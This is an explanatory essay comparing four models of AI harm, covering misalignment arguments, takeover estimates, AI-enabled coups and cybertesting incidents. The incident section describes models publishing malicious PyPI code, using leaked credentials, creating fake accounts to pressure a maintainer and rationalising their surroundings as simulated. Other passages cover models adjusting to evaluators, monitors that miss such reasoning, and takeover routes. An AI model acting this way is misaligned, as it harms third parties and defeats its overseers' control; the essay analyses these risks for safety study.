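# Comparing and Ranking AI Risk Frameworks: Alignment, Political-Regulatory, Long-Tail and Economic-Systemic Models of Harm

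## The four frameworks and how to set them side by side

An AI risk framework is a model of how artificial intelligence causes harm, including what fails, the steps that lead to harm, what is lost and when. People need such models because they use the phrase "AI risk" for very different expectations. One researcher worries about a machine that deceives its makers, another about a president who no longer needs willing soldiers and officials, and a third about office workers who can no longer earn a wage from their skills. All three may call for more AI safety but disagree about what to fund and which laws to pass. Four frameworks capture much of this disagreement. Each centers on a different failure mode, meaning the way a system, an institution or an economy goes wrong.

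The alignment-based framework starts from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In the extreme case, this ends in AI takeover, where AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. It is Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most mental work. The paper describes a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has the knowledge to recognise them as wrong. If those answers concerned whether the next model was safe to release, the developers would approve a model that they should have held back.

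In the political-regulatory framework, the technology may work exactly as ordered, and the harm comes from the people who give the orders or from those who fail to restrain them. Either a small group gains control that others can no longer check (power concentration), or companies and states race each other while regulators fall behind. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on a computer science blog, gives the example of AI tax agents that a government turns on its political opponents. The agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign, as human officials might. Better alignment would not solve this problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, presents the first two frameworks as a dilemma: a misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, and an aligned one would give whoever controls it an unprecedented concentration of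 power. The paper doubts that any human can be trusted with that much.

The long-tail framework deals with heavy-tailed losses, in which a few extreme events make up much of the expected total. For example, many amateurs might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Nearly all would fail, and the yearly figures would look reassuring until one succeeded and caused an epidemic that killed more people than all earlier AI accidents combined. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

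In the economic-systemic framework, AI can cause harm without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a law firm stops hiring trainees because software drafts contracts more cheaply. Its rivals do the same, and after some years a town that depended on office work has lost the wages and tax revenue from those jobs. If this process goes far enough, it becomes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover attempt.

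This four-way division is one of several groupings and not an official standard. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses five areas: crime and misuse, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It leaves out military uses, so a ranking based on its list would omit autonomous weapons. The essay on Windows on Theory has separate categories for a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states and for a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and no single cause stands out. Its author guesses that a bad outcome would most likely take this last form. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, separates misuse by individuals from misuse by states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) surveys more than a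 dozen such schemes and calls the way researchers select and sort these risks "fairly subjective", which seems right.

### From accident and misuse to structure

Many of these groupings build on the distinction between misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as when a campaign spreads a fake video to discredit a rival. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both terms but objected that they focus attention on the last step before the harm, the culprit or the faulty machine, when the causes often go back much further. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and environment in which people build and use a technology.

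Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The railways may have made war more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

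Structural pressures such as competition also affect how safely AI is built. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. To judge whether an apparent accident like this needs a structural explanation, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the danger. If not, they suggest asking what made the situation dangerous before asking what triggered the harm, just as one might ask how a slope became so steep before asking what set off an avalanche.

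Shah and colleagues kept misuse and structural risk and split accidents in two. Their "misalignment" is harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Their "mistakes" are harms that the system does not foresee, such as when an AI agent overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They grouped risks by remedy, since stopping a hostile user takes different measures from stopping a misaligned system. They then set aside mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should handle them, and structural risks, because a developer has little influence over norms and institutions. This division is sensible for a company, but a government that adopted it would leave out much of what governments are responsible for.

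The four frameworks draw on these categories unevenly. The alignment-based framework comes from the accident category. The economic-systemic framework is almost entirely structural, while the political-regulatory one combines misuse (such as a coup) with structural risk (such as a race). The long-tail framework comes from none of these categories. It sorts harms by the distribution of losses, with little regard to their cause, which is why the four frameworks can overlap.

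### Where the frameworks fall in two current classifications

More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. It divides risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and human autonomy. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI ability, so it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed.

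The other classification, presented in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, is a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) dates the present count to December 2025. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they needed two taxonomies because some of their sources listed causes and others listed hazards, and the two kinds of list could not be combined. The second taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it is caused before or after deployment.

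The table places the four frameworks in both schemes. The placements are a matter of judgement, and neither team published them.

| Framework | Bengio and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment-based | Malfunctions (loss of control) | AI system safety, failures and limitations (AI pursuing its own goals) |
| Political-regulatory | No heading of its own; partly malicious use (influence and manipulation) | Socioeconomic and environmental (power centralisation, competitive dynamics, governance failure); malicious actors (surveillance and influence at scale) |
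| Long-tail | Spread over malicious use (cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks) and malfunctions (loss of control) | Spread over malicious actors (weapons and mass harm) and AI system safety (dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks) |
| Economic-systemic | Systemic risks (labour market, human autonomy) | Socioeconomic and environmental (inequality, devaluation of human effort); human-computer interaction (loss of human agency) |

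Two cells in the table could mislead readers. The eight risk headings in the report by Bengio and colleagues do not include a seizure of power or a failed regulator, so a reader who treats them as a full list will downgrade the political-regulatory framework before comparing it with the others. The term "systemic risk" also has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society. In the EU's AI Act, it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and Chin notes that the Act's code of practice counts loss of control and cyber offence as systemic risks. The term may therefore refer to risks in the first row of the table when an EU lawyer uses it and the last row when an economist does.

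The MIT database shows how often authors listed a risk, not how probable or damaging it is, so it shouldn't be read as a ranking. In the version that Slattery and colleagues analysed, with 1,612 risks from 65 classifications, exposure to toxic content made up 8 per cent of the entries, AI pursuing its own goals 7 per cent, and competitive dynamics 1 per cent. The average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains and none covered all of them, which is a good reason to check what a list omits before using it.

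### What people mean by "risk"

Disputes about ranking often go wrong one step earlier, at the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates several technical meanings and illustrates them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk in the sense of an unwanted event. Smoking is a risk in the sense of a cause. "The risk is about 50 per cent" gives the probability that smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life. A fourth meaning, which spread after an American study of reactor safety in 1975, is expected loss:

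expected loss = probability of the event × severity if it happens

Four people could seem to disagree about the biggest AI risk and all be right. The first names the race between companies, which is a cause. The second names an engineered pandemic, which is an event. The third ranks risks by probability and names online fraud, because it is already happening. The fourth names extinction, because even a small chance multiplied by so great a loss exceeds everything else.

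The last two meanings can rank the same harms in opposite orders. In an invented example, one harm has a 50 per cent chance of occurring this decade and would cause 1,000 deaths, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cause 10 million. The first is 500 times as probable, but the second has 20 times the expected loss, at 10,000 deaths against 500. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which is close to the fourth meaning. Anyone who reads an expert ranking, such as the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has to check which quantity the experts were judging.

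The encyclopedia adds a fifth, narrower meaning from decision theory, in which a choice is "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with dice. Almost no choices outside a textbook meet this condition, and choices about a new technology certainly do not, so any probability used to compare these frameworks is an estimate.

### Five questions for each framework

Comparing a coup with a pandemic requires asking the same questions about both. Five questions cover most of the comparison: who or what causes the harm, which safeguard fails, what people lose, when they lose it, and whether anyone can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) provides the basis for this format by separating the initiating failure, its spread, the barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of any means of recovery. Each needs its own evidence. For the alignment-based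 framework, an experiment in which a model deceives its testers helps answer the first question, but it doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught the deception or whether people could have recovered.

| | Alignment-based | Political-regulatory | Long-tail | Economic-systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | An AI system with unintended goals | Leaders, companies or states seeking power or advantage | An attacker, a faulty system or a chain of small failures | Many firms, agencies and buyers, each acting normally |
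| Which safeguard fails? | Testing, monitoring, shutdown | Courts, elections, regulators, officials who refuse orders | Access controls, and emergency services sized for ordinary events | The dependence of employers and states on human work |
| What do people lose? | Control, possibly their lives | Freedom and the power to remove their rulers | Many lives or vital services at once | Income first, then influence |
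| When? | Once systems can evade control | When one group gets far enough ahead, or law far enough behind | In any year, perhaps with no warning | Over years or decades |
| Can anyone undo it? | Hardly, after a takeover | With difficulty, since the rulers hold the means | Often, unless the event is extreme enough | Early on yes, later perhaps not |

The third question needs a stated threshold, because writers use "catastrophic" for different amounts of damage. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, some 800 million people, being affected but not necessarily killed. Both sources reserve "existential" for the permanent loss of humanity's potential, through extinction or otherwise.

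The World Internet Conference bases the response to a harm on its timing and reversibility. Harms that are frequent and spread fast call for quick containment, while slow ones allow monitoring and early correction. Where the damage may be wide and hard to reverse, it wants tests and capability limits in place before deployment. The economic-systemic column is least settled on reversibility. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Proponents of the framework have to show how people would lose these.

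### Earliest and binding risks

Even a completed form does not produce a single ranking, because "which comes first?" can mean two things. The earliest risk is the one people expect to cause serious harm soonest. The binding risk is the one whose removal would most improve the chance of a good outcome, whether or not it is also the earliest.

Suppose a couple opens a restaurant and hopes to be in business five years later. Their second-hand cold store will almost certainly break down in the first summer and spoil a month's worth of food, but this has only a 5 per cent chance of closing them down. In the third year their lease ends, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the landlord will refuse to renew it, which would finish the business. If the two risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5 per cent. A new cold store would raise it to 50 per cent and a secure lease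 would raise it to 95 per cent, so the lease is the binding risk even though the cold store is the earliest.

The answer also depends on the goal. If the couple only want to get through one year and then sell their equipment, the lease no longer matters, and the cold store is both the earliest risk and the binding one. People who rank AI risks also differ over what they want to secure and for how long, so two of them can accept every cell of the table above and still name different binding risks.

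## The alignment-based model: AI systems that pursue the wrong goals

Researchers who see misalignment as the binding risk usually envisage a chain of five steps. Developers train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The system learns goals that fit the proxy but differ from what the developers intended. It starts to acquire money, computing power and access to other machines, because these would help with almost any goal. Its supervisors fail to notice or fail to stop it. Finally, they lose the ability to correct it. Experiments support the early steps quite well, but the case for the later ones rests mostly on argument. Estimates of the probability of the whole chain range from about 1 per cent to near-certainty.

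### How a training score could lead to a bid for power

Developers can't write "be helpful" as a formula, so they score a model and adjust it until the score goes up. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the score on people's ratings of the model's answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned at a lecture in November 2026 that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals those people intended, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

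Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

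Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour in new conditions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end. A better score would have fixed the boat but not the coin game, because getting the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour on every training level.

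Neither program sought power. The argument that a wrong goal can become a dangerous one depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A school-leaver who cannot decide between medicine and law still has good reason to save money and get high grades, because they help with both. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies this idea to AI. It argues that a system that makes plans and understands the world would by default have reasons to gain and keep power, whatever its objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people containing it.

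Oversight is difficult because a misaligned system could pass its tests and misbehave later if it knows that it is an AI and can tell training from deployment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this situational awareness as a separate condition of the argument. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that models already notice tests and adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until a grab for power was worth the risk of getting caught.

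A system could take the last step, from seeking power to holding it, in many ways. It might hack into computers to run more copies of itself, steal or earn money, pay people to work for it, or sway public debate. Christiano argued that it could also recruit human allies and sow confusion, so that ordinary people could not tell whether AI or an abusive government had caused the trouble. Carlsmith also stresses the obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, many kinds of research need laboratories and workers, and people who detect the attempt will resist it.

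### Carlsmith's estimate in six premises

Carlsmith's report split this reasoning into premises and assigned a probability to each. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The right-hand column, calculated from his figures, shows what the overall probability would be if that row's premise were certain and the other figures were unchanged.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Result if this premise were certain |
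|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
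| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. He considered adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without restating the six figures.

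Premises 3 and 5 could raise the result the most, and making both certain would bring it to 32 per cent. No single premise has more power than the others to lower it, since halving any of them halves the product. He doubted premise 3 partly because of its wording, which requires a system to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. He also thought that training hard against every visible sign of power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy, which requires successful deception, a mistake by the developer or a rival willing to take the risk.

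On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. He expected a series of smaller failures first, followed by recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. This correction could fail if AI did much of the work of improving AI, because capabilities might then rise faster than people could learn from the failures.

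The sixth premise may seem obvious, but some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith answers with the example of a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. A program built to lose will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

The estimate dates from 2021, when the first two premises were forecasts about distant technology. A reader who believes the systems of 2026 have confirmed both, and who keeps the probabilities of the other four premises unchanged, gets about 10 per cent.

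### Why multiplying the stages can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to produce a low estimate. Someone reluctant to give any premise a probability above 80 per cent will end up with at most 26 per cent for an argument with six premises and 11 per cent for one with ten, whatever the argument is about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

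Forecasters may also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. To estimate premise 5, they must assume that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite every earlier warning. A world that let this happen is probably worse than ours at responding, so a forecaster who pictures today's institutions will set the probability too low. Carlsmith adds that the conclusion could be true even if one of his premises were false, so on his own assumptions the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

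He defends the method by arguing that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he admits he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. With a range that wide, the list is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

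### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of mental work) using anything like current methods, everyone will almost certainly die. They therefore disagree little with Carlsmith's first two premises, except that they want governments to agree to stop the work. They reject the doubt he allows in the next three.

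On premise 3, they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them and cannot choose the drives that result. In a similar way, evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners without calories. On premise 4, they expect that almost any set of strange drives would give a superintelligence some better use for the planet's resources than keeping people alive. They compare premise 5 to a chess match between a beginner and the best program, where the winner is predictable even though the moves are not. In their view, smaller failures would not save us, because people learn little from a system they can correct about one they cannot, and a failure with the second kind would leave no chance to try again.

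The conclusion is nearly certain only if each premise is even more certain. If the first two premises are granted and each of the other four has a probability of 95 per cent, the combined probability is 81 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 96 per cent. Yudkowsky would object that these premises are not independent, since one large gap in ability would make them all true. That may be right if the gap opens suddenly. If it opens over several years, developers will see many systems that are capable enough to misbehave seriously but still weak enough to stop, and they will have more than one attempt at alignment. Some systems of this kind appeared in 2026.

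### Claude models in real computer systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions.

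In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, an email address and a phone number. It tried to use other people's credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of its package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

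This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The model needed an email address only as a step toward the hidden data, yet it went to great lengths to get one. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, no coordination between systems and no attempt at concealment. The incidents therefore support the claim that capable systems will acquire resources that nobody authorised, but they don't show a system seeking lasting power.

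In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation after re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The company now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, but continued in most re-runs.

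The assessment gives less information about where the behaviour came from. Under the alignment-based model, the source should be a flawed training score, but Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more frequent during training. Adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced it.

The evidence on the oversight step is mixed. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

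The finding about concealment covers only those four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in a separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the most severe run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute found no real-world harm, but the model was deceiving a real person who had no part in the test.

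Follow-up experiments make it harder to explain the attacks as a simple misunderstanding. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated copies of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to attack.

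### METR's review and Christiano's warning

One explanation for why this behavior has not led to anything worse is that the models' capabilities are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave this explanation in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little danger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because of those limits. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

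The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the reviewers say the company removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions. Anthropic's own argument has a similar weak point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is unknown to the company, but rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, notes that the company had raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

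In July 2026, then, the models' lack of ability was the main thing blocking the last step in the chain. That protection weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Carlsmith thought that if AI research were automated, learning from failures might come too late.

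Christiano is much more worried about the near future. He opened a series of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months", as Field reported. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which is roughly Carlsmith's revised estimate for the whole period to 2070.

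The two figures measure slightly different things. In the words that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes from the first lecture, Christiano means a situation in which AI systems call the shots on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. Because he knows the technology well, his warning is good evidence that informed people take the last steps of the chain seriously, but it adds no new observation of those steps.

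### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how humanity could survive AI, whereas most of this debate is about how AI could destroy humanity. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to believe that one of these premises is false, and the paper identifies four main ways one could be.

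Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough. The three philosophers doubt this because AI can help to improve AI, and because millions of systems with merely human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. Sceptics reply that language models may never learn to plan or may run out of human writing to learn from. Such limits might delay progress for decades, but the paper's time frame is thousands of years. Tests in which models work on a break-in for up to 34 hours also weaken the objection about planning.

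Humanity might instead ban the research, but this would be difficult because every country and company gains by continuing while others stop. A defender of this story can cite the treaties against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning as precedents, and can add that governments could monitor the scarce specialised chips that large models need.

In the third story, powerful AI exists but has goals that leave people unharmed. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict here, since people and AI systems would compete for scarce resources and people intend to keep AI under control. Carlsmith's point about training against visible power-seeking is the hopeful reply. The fourth story relies on people detecting and disabling any dangerous system. Cappelen and colleagues object that increasingly powerful systems require increasingly reliable safeguards, and that reliability has limits. But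 people can improve the safeguards after each failure they contain, provided that failures grow worse gradually.

Humanity survives if any one of the four holds. If each has an even chance of holding once the ones before it have failed, the risk of destruction is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. To push that risk below 1 per cent, each would need a chance of about 68 per cent. The paper concludes that an optimist must be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. A 68 per cent chance does not sound unreasonable in itself, but the four can fail together, which is a harder problem for the optimist. The race that prevents a ban also pushes companies to rush alignment and monitoring, so the later chances should be lower once the ban has failed.

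These estimates also depend on what "survive" means. Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Christiano would call the same outcome a takeover.

### How strong a claim about power does the argument need?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, more directly criticises the link between unintended goals and the pursuit of power. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. The fact that power would be useful for most goals does not imply that a system will pursue it, just as few people rob banks even though money would help with most of their plans. It gives even less reason to think that a system will pursue enough power to disempower everyone.

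Defenders can reply that their argument requires only some systems to behave this way. Companies are building agents to finish long, difficult tasks, and an agent that gathers whatever it needs will finish more of them, so training may favour this behaviour. Mythos 5's search for money and a phone number fits this reply, but it also fits Thorstad's point because the model stayed within its task.

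The criticism weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than Carlsmith's. Their near-certainty depends on almost every superintelligence seeking decisive power, while Carlsmith's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent already allows for a good chance that this is false.

### Why this model treats alignment as binding

Carlsmith's argument fails if any one premise is false, so a lasting ban on building capable systems would remove the danger, as would solving alignment. Supporters of this framework concentrate on alignment because the incentives to build such systems are so strong, and because a misaligned system with enough ability would undermine the other remedies, since it could evade monitors and mislead regulators. People can usually recover from a bad law or a deep recession, but after a takeover they would no longer have the power to do so.

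Alignment is the binding risk only if a takeover is probable enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 5 per cent, the chance of a permanent human dictatorship is 20 per cent, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is then 76 per cent. Solving alignment would raise it to 80 per cent, while preventing the dictatorship would raise it to 95 per cent. If the chance of takeover is instead 50 per cent, the chance of avoiding both is 40 per cent. Solving alignment would double that to 80 per cent, while preventing the dictatorship would raise it to 50 per cent. Critics who call catastrophic misalignment speculative are disputing the probability of takeover. The calculation also assumes that solving alignment leaves other dangers unchanged, although aligned systems may be easier to misuse.

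Confidence in the alignment-based model should rise most if an AI system acquires money or access that its task does not require, or keeps either after the task ends, because the 2026 incidents did not go this far. It should also rise if a system hides its actions from its own developer, or if reckless behaviour increases from one generation of systems to the next despite training against it.

Confidence in the alignment-based model should fall if reckless behaviour keeps declining as capabilities grow, or if outside reviewers with full access start to rate the risk as low because of the AI systems' alignment rather than their limits. There is some early evidence of a decline. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only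 after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means outside the laboratory. Records of how models behave in ordinary work, where nothing suggests a test, would be better evidence.

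## The political-regulatory model: seized power, races and failed regulation

If the newest models also behave better than older ones outside the laboratory, AI systems will more often do what their operators want. The political-regulatory model concerns what those operators want and who can stop them. It covers three failures that people often treat as one. A few people may use AI to seize power. Rival companies or states may cut safety work because each fears losing to the others. Governments may regulate too late, too weakly or in ways that cause harm.

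These failures involve different degrees of ill will. A coup requires someone who intends to take power illegitimately, while a race requires only competitors who would all prefer to be careful but would fall behind if they were careful alone. A regulator can fail without either, for instance because it employs nobody who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A remedy for one failure can also worsen another. Merging the leading developers into one national project would end the race between them, but would make a coup easier by putting the most powerful systems under a single management.

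### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse, leak or strike. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize power illegitimately and rely on AI in place of human supporters.

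In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how ordinary coups work. He said that plotters try to convince every army unit that the others have already accepted the new regime, and rarely have to defeat the rest of the army. This is why they capture radio stations and announce that the generals are with them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest don't know that they all oppose the plot. Mature democracies rarely face military coups because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson thinks these countries are less safe from an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

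AI could help a leader seize power in three ways. The simplest is through open loyalty to that leader. Suppose war looks likely and an army hurries to replace soldiers with autonomous robots. The president insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he later sends them to clear protesters from the capital, they go, although human soldiers might have refused.

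A system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies the most likely people to arrange this. In 2025 it judged that doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, so this route depends heavily on future abilities. Davidson said on AXRP that armed forces use hundreds of different systems, which contractors and security staff review, and that secretly controlling them all might be impossible.

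The last route is exclusive access. A handful of executives or officials might control systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and use them to outmanoeuvre every opponent. The report gives three reasons to expect narrow access: training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and governments may centralise development for security reasons.

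Davidson thinks a president has an easier path than a company, because a president can demand loyal systems in public and claim a legal right to them, while a company would have to hide its plan for years.

### How the steps compare with an AI takeover

| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the wish for power come from? | Training produces goals that nobody intended | A leader already has it |
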